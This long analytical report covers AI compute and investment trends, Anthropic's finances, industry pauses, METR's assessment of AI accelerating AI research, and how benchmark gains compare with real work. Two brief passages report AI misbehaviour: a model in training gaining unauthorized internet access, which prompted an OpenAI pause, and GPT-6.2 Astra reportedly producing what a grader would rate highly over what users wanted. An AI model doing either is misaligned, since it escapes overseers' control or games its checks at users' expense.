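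Some projects are much quicker. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and gigawatt sites now take about two years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But Meta's Hyperion is not due to reach its planned size, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2, until January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the record will take about 11 months to double instead of seven.

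### Whether the trends can last to 2030

Epoch AI has argued both that the trends can continue to 2030 and that compute growth will soon slow. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, it examined compute, investment, data, chips and energy, and found no compelling reason why any of them would stop growth before 2030. By 2030, the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models when the report was written, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The most likely causes of a slowdown would be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or power.

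Epoch takes that first risk more seriously in its argument about lead times. Investors increase their spending perhaps tenfold at a time, rather than 1,000-fold in one step, and wait to see what it earns before deciding again. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, so the decisions come further apart. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made this argument. If that trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch allows that the effect could be half as strong.

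These positions are closer than they look. The lead-time argument concerns a company's total compute, and Epoch expected training runs to keep growing fivefold for another year or two because companies could devote more of their compute to training. *AI in 2030* assumes that investment keeps growing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues are less definite and consider a slowdown, steady growth and acceleration all plausible up to 2030.

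Spending hasn't slowed in the way the lead-time argument predicted. Anthropic's compute spending has since grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above 2.2-fold. But it has become clearer how little room remains for further growth. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer gain share from other companies, continuing to quadruple their compute would require total spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Growth of two to three times a year to 2030 therefore looks much better supported than growth of five times.

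### How revenue and borrowing pay for the next cluster

AI companies can't pay for their clusters out of current profits. They use their current revenue to persuade lenders and investors that future revenue will be much larger, and they commit that expected revenue to long contracts for compute. Anthropic's stock-market filing of autumn 2026 is the most detailed account of how this works.

Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In 2026 it took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. US rules require audited annual accounts in the filing these figures come from, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited. The "annualized" revenue that companies and newspapers quote is weaker evidence still, because it assumes that revenue will continue all year at the rate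 of a recent month or quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice its actual revenue that year.

Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought on short contracts, which costs much more than compute on long ones. The loss also reflects $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, so it doesn't show that selling access to Claude is unprofitable.

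To replace the expensive short contracts, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to compute and infrastructure. If it has to pay this evenly over five years, the length of one of its large chip leases, it will owe $179 billion a year. Compute cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59% of the $17 billion in revenue. At the same proportion, $179 billion of compute requires about $300 billion in yearly revenue, 4.5 times the third quarter's annual rate. Anthropic would get there within a year if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but would need about four years at 10%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It treats the slower third quarter as the main open question, because demand for Claude's coding tools may be approaching saturation.

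Borrowing covers the period between paying for equipment and earning money from it. Epoch AI traced one deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Anthropic signed a five-year lease with a company that exists only for this transaction. Investors lend that company up to $34.5 billion to buy the chips, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips.

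Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU sold, guarantees most of this debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, and who are repaid last, get 8.5%. Google similarly covers part of the losses on the five data centers if Fluidstack can't pay the rent. Those projects borrowed another $15.2 billion before the buildings existed.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged, which is good evidence that they will lend against future growth. But the deals depend on guarantees from suppliers whose profits come from the AI boom. If demand collapsed, Broadcom would have to cover Anthropic's missed payments just as its own chip sales fell.

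### If investors lose confidence

The largest technology companies are also reaching the limit of what they can fund from their operations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their planned spending on AI for the year at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up reserves to keep building.

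A fall in confidence would first affect interest rates and new contracts. Raising the rate on the $24 billion of guaranteed debt from 5.75% to 8.5% would add $660 million a year in interest. New projects would look less profitable, and some would never start. Existing contracts would still bind the companies that signed them. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $79.4 billion. Together these would cover about 15 months of payments at $179 billion a year if it had no revenue.

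A financial shock would take time to affect training compute, because data centers already under construction would open over the next two years and chips already in place would keep running. If spending on new chips held steady, the computing power sold would still rise as chips improved, by about 50% a year instead of 2.5-fold. A shock would therefore be more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

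By November 2026, AI shares had lost ground over worries about spending, weak demand and uncertain returns, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Even so, Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November, and its shares rose by a third on the first day. Investors were still willing to fund the fastest-growing company, though this doesn't show that weaker competitors could raise money too.

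### Pauses and calls to slow down

Companies can also decide to train more slowly than their chips and money allow. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing the development of automated AI. The letter doesn't call for an immediate pause. It argues that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that they don't yet have the means to do it together.

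OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It attributed the pause to a security incident and early evidence that its next model might have critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It paused again in September after a model in training gained unauthorized internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company now intends to train these models without internet access until it has better safeguards (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*).

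In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Within hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

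On 30 November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who already have. Smaller research runs continue. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

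The case against slowing rests mainly on competition. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point to rivalry between companies and countries, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump, whose administration fears losing its lead over China. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

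The chip figures weaken the argument about China but don't settle it. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, and a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A delay of weeks would barely change the American lead. But Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are much closer in quality to American models than those shares suggest, so a delay of a year or two would carry more risk.

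Amodei has concluded that only a law can make every company comply. He proposes mandatory testing, risk assessments before each training run and independent assessors inside the companies. So far the United States has a voluntary accord, which the White House and six companies agreed to in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January. Neither commitment limits how fast they may train models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord and a new campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

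The pauses have had no visible effect on the trend so far, and pauses this short wouldn't be expected to. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases by about 5% in 11 days and 20% in six weeks. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay makes them about 23% shorter at any given date than they would have been without it, which is far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Anthropic's postponed run couldn't affect the autumn's results because it wasn't due to start until November.

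Postponing a run also doesn't reduce the supply of chips. Anthropic can use the spare capacity to serve customers, which is valuable because it is paying a premium for short-term compute, and the January run can be larger than the one planned for November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei pledged, when the company went public, that it would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe. The six-week delay is about a ninth of the shortest one he described in September, and each further month would make the $895 billion in commitments harder to pay for.

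## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies have to buy their chips and electricity, but their own models can do part of the research. A more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce a still more capable model that helps even more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a weak version of it has existed for years. John Thickstun of Cornell University points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. It is unclear whether the loop has become strong enough to keep speeding up progress without ever more people, chips and money.

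### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Whenever algorithmic efficiency doubles, the next doubling usually becomes harder, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. But AI systems have also become better at research, so a company gets through more of it each month. Suppose the next doubling takes d times as much research as the last one, and the company now does u times as much research per month. If the last doubling took T months, the next one takes

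T · d/u

Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last if u is greater than d. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If u is smaller, growth slows even though AI is helping more than ever.

In these two invented cases, the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before (d = 2).

| Doubling | Fading case (u = 1.5) | Accelerating case (u = 2.5) |
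|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 9.6 months |
| Third | 21 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 28 months | 6.1 months |
| Fifth | 38 months | 4.9 months |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. In the fading case, the company does five times as much research per month during the fifth doubling as during the first, but progress is only a third as fast.

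Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

r · p · c > 1

where r is the long-run gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, p the gain in research effort from 1% more capability, and c the gain in capability from 1% more efficiency. The product is the strength of the loop, and it equals 0.58 in the fading case and 1.32 in the accelerating one. Above 1, progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

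Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, progress slows down even when machines do all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain of an acceleration, writing in 1965 that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

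How quickly ideas become harder to find is uncertain. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1, which corresponds to d = 2. But some estimates put efficiency growth as high as tenfold a year. If effort still triples, r is then about 2.1, and each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last. In that case, the fading case, where u is 1.5, would accelerate.

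A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate and the loop has a strength s below 1. AI's help adds a fraction s to the pace of progress, the extra progress adds s² through still better AI, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

A loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and the pace then stays there. A doubled pace therefore doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold.

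### Experiments, judgment and waiting time

AI can't speed up everything that a research project needs. If it makes a share f of the work a times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/a)

For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

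Much of the remaining time goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI agents can propose far more experiments than people can, but a company with three times as many chips can run only about three times as many experiments of the same size.

Better judgment about which experiments to run would ease this shortage. The *TasteVal* comparison suggests that AI may already save experimental compute on problems with quick feedback. METR has found agents much weaker at strategic judgment, which matters more when it takes months to learn whether a project was a good idea.

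Developers also need time to train a new model before a better algorithm can contribute to research through it. Amodei wants Congress to add a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). However quickly the AI worked, that would allow at most about six generations a year with the 60-day wait, or four with the 90-day wait.

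Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some algorithms much more than others, which would cause temporary spurts of growth. Suppose a training run depends on two processes that each use half of its compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run needs 45% less compute. Reducing that process's remaining compute to zero would save only another 5% of the original amount, so further gains would have to come mostly from the other process. Some processes are also near a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

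More capable AI can also relieve the shortage of chips by bringing in revenue to buy more of them. But this depends on customers, lenders and construction work, so it takes much longer than improving software.

### What Anthropic and its staff report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to Claude, but had not reached the point where an AI could design and develop its successor alone. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024.

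Neither figure measures how much faster the research has become. AI-written code can be longer than necessary, and easier coding leads people to build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. The share of research that Claude "leads" is more relevant to the loop. The Los Angeles Times reported that this share was 26% in September. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

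thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first 26%. Anthropic presumably gave Claude the easiest ones first.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was twice the gain they had claimed with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

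Outside estimates are much lower. When an earlier Mythos model appeared to make staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real gain at about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. This was a low-confidence guess that predates the newest models. METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, objecting to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's own earlier research had found that people judge such gains badly.

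The 12-fold figure could be right even if a company progresses only twice as fast. The formula for partial speed-ups gives that result if staff work takes up about half of a project's time and experiments and waiting take up the rest. But if people overestimate their gains, the polls provide no evidence about the bottlenecks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, internal surveys, staff numbers and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive.

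The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The newest data points are unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, excluded these models and showed a 1.7-fold speed-up.

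Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if progress were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubt about whether the index measures the right thing.

METR was confident that training compute hadn't started to grow faster, so improvements in algorithms, data and training methods must have sped up more than overall progress did. If these improvements and compute growth each accounted for half of the earlier progress, the improvements would have to come 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

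METR estimates that AI itself causes about 80% of the current speed-up, a figure also reported in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without its help the pace would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't account for how long it has lasted.

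AI still contributes mainly by assisting people. METR, quoted by the news site KSL, found that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to. METR saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

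Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages, including the analysis of the bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

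The rise in test scores is therefore better supported than the explanation for it. METR had unusually good access and accepts no payment for its evaluations, so its judgment deserves weight. But even the people who saw the unredacted evidence disagreed about how to interpret it.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for more capable models, includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI's work is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal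 and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Anthropic judged in an August risk report that its models were still below the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. The review also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

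Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's publication. It had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had determined that the threshold was met. The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the amendment, it had said that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

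The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the filing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on a forecast, not a new measurement. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the weeks after METR's report.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which METR lists as one reason it might be overestimating the speed-up. If the earlier pace was 25% below Anthropic's normal pace, the 1.9-fold speed-up shrinks to about 1.4-fold.

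A company can also improve quickly because it is catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best models gain 14 index points a year and a company starts ten points behind. If it catches up within a year, it gains 24 points, 1.7 times the leaders' pace, even if AI does none of its research. Public data give this explanation some support. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, scores on Epoch's index rose by slightly less than 15 points a year, hardly faster than the trend since late 2024.

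But catching up can't explain gains by a company that is already ahead, and 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's three newest internal models as better than any the public has seen. Competitors have unreleased models too, so Anthropic's lead may be smaller than that comparison suggests. Comparable internal scores from OpenAI and Google would do more to settle this than further scores from Anthropic.

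Rising spending is harder to rule out. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* relays the objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than the progress. (The blog's author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity.) METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, because companies also need compute for experiments and for running the agents that help with research. If a company's pace doubles while its research spending quadruples, each dollar buys half as much progress as before. The loop would then depend on ever larger budgets and couldn't sustain itself.

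The index may also exaggerate the improvement, since most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists several other possible explanations for METR's result, including a one-time jump, developers aiming at the benchmarks, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. He adds that even accelerating gains would have limited near-term social effects if they remained mostly in mathematics and coding.

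Narrow gains could still sustain the feedback loop, because much AI research is coding and optimization. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

### Whether the speed-up will last

The best public estimate suggests that AI's acceleration of AI research was not self-sustaining in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for it to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity each year, and a 15% gain to a sevenfold rise.

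Even at about 60% of the strength needed to sustain itself, the loop could explain most of what METR found. By the earlier formula, it would eventually make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. That is close to the 2.8-fold speed-up in algorithms, data and training methods that METR's result would require if these had contributed half of the earlier progress. But the 9% figure is based on the same kind of self-reports that METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

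In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop is far weaker. It would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. A loop that weak would speed up algorithmic progress by at most a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of a near-doubling, though Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

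At the other extreme, Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Compounding requires the speed-up to cause further speed-ups, and a single measured change of pace can't show whether that is happening. The table gives three possible continuations, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's old pace.

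| Year ending in October | Temporary spurt | Lasting higher pace | Compounding acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

In the last column, the pace rises by the same factor every year. All three possibilities look the same for 2026, so the existing data aren't enough to distinguish them. Another year of scores probably would be, even with intervals as wide as METR's, but by then a company whose pace was compounding would already be progressing several times as fast as before.

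Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish data that could provide some evidence sooner: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If progress kept accelerating while spending grew at its old rate, rising budgets would no longer explain it well. Gains mainly in making programs run faster on existing chips would suggest a limited speedup, since programs can't use more than the chips' full capacity. Gains in the design of the models themselves would be more significant, because researchers need expensive training runs to test them.

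A lasting acceleration should eventually appear at other companies and on tasks without automatic scoring. *TasteVal* found that AI models needed less and less experimental compute to match experts, but it found no acceleration in the quality of the models' final results.

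## How far gains on tests carry over into real work

Benchmark tasks come with a full description and usually a program that marks the answer, but ordinary work often has neither. An agent may have to work out what a colleague wanted, and it may take weeks to find out whether the result was good. AI companies have begun to publish how their own agents do on such work, and METR has run experiments with professional programmers. Both show smaller gains than the benchmarks do.

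### OpenAI's record of its own agents

In November 2026 OpenAI reported how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate doubled to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
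| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. Agents did worst at writing code for OpenAI's own systems, although programming is among the fields where benchmark scores have risen fastest.

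These rates are estimates. For a first report in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This overstates the agents' success rate if vague tasks are both harder to judge and harder to do. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that report also needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI has since revised its method, and the November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

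OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed, and this could bias the trend in either direction. By September researchers were giving agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate. But they were also using agents much more for monitoring and technical help, which would raise the rate because agents do best at those tasks. Suppose agents complete 80% of the easy tasks of a given length and 20% of the hard ones. If half the tasks are hard, the overall rate is 50%. If the agents improve to 90% and 30%, but three quarters of the tasks are now hard, the overall rate falls to 45%.

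Researchers value the agents highly even though the agents fail so often. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These sacrifices were hypothetical, but the company does pay for heavy use. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent work a day. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* cites staff who said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one pretraining researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones.

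### Hours at 50% success, minutes at 80%

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts such data into time horizons. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. This estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it launched Gemini 4 Argon, he estimates about nine minutes. Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

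A horizon of 16 minutes sounds incompatible with agents completing nearly half of all two- to four-hour tasks, but both can be true of the same agents. Counting the tasks in OpenAI's two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), METR's curve passes through the reported success rates with these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
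| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizons, because they are far shorter than two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in these data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 10 minutes, and if it were 33%, about 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck, especially as he adjusted OpenAI's success rates and this calculation uses them unadjusted.

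The table supports Naam on the trend in the 80% horizon, which grew by only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The two horizons grew at different rates because success came to depend less on the length of a task. Halving the length doubled the odds of success in March but raised them only 1.6-fold by October.

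The kind of work probably matters more now. If agents do badly at some kinds of work whatever the length of the task, their average success across all kinds reaches 80% only on very short tasks. In that case, the sixteen-minute figure understates what agents can do when monitoring training runs, where they already succeed 79% of the time, and overstates what they can do with the code that serves models to users.

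The gap in level also remains at 50%. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. Some of the gap may come from whose time is measured, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows its systems, that difference could explain most or all of an 18-fold gap, though not a 33-fold one. Naam puts the effect at tenfold at most.

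The growth rate matters more than the present size of the gap. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, so if the 80% horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark estimate in a year and a half. If it kept growing by 30% every seven months, it would take nearly eight years. Naam gives strong evidence that a manager can't tell from a benchmark horizon how long a task an agent can do unsupervised. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because it depends on seven months of data from one company, whose researchers kept changing what they delegated.

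### Trials with working programmers

Success rates don't show how much time agents save. To measure that, METR ran an experiment from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers didn't notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

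METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

The second trial probably understates the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

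A few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 10%, but her saving on all ten is 37%. METR also found it hard to time people who ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. It calls the data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown, but thinks programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

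Programmers' own estimates are much higher. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, depending on the question. The two can differ because someone may use AI to build a chart display in an hour that would otherwise have taken two days, even if the display isn't worth two days' work.

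Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, but METR's trial at about that time found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could see the finished work of two and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may also have attracted people with strong views about AI.

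### Why agents do better on tests than at work

The goal of a task is often unclear because people leave out things they assume a colleague would know, and sometimes they don't know what they want until they see a first attempt. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He adds that it tends to produce what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Training against automatic graders could therefore raise test scores more than usefulness. The models' poor results on METR's tests of judgment are consistent with this.

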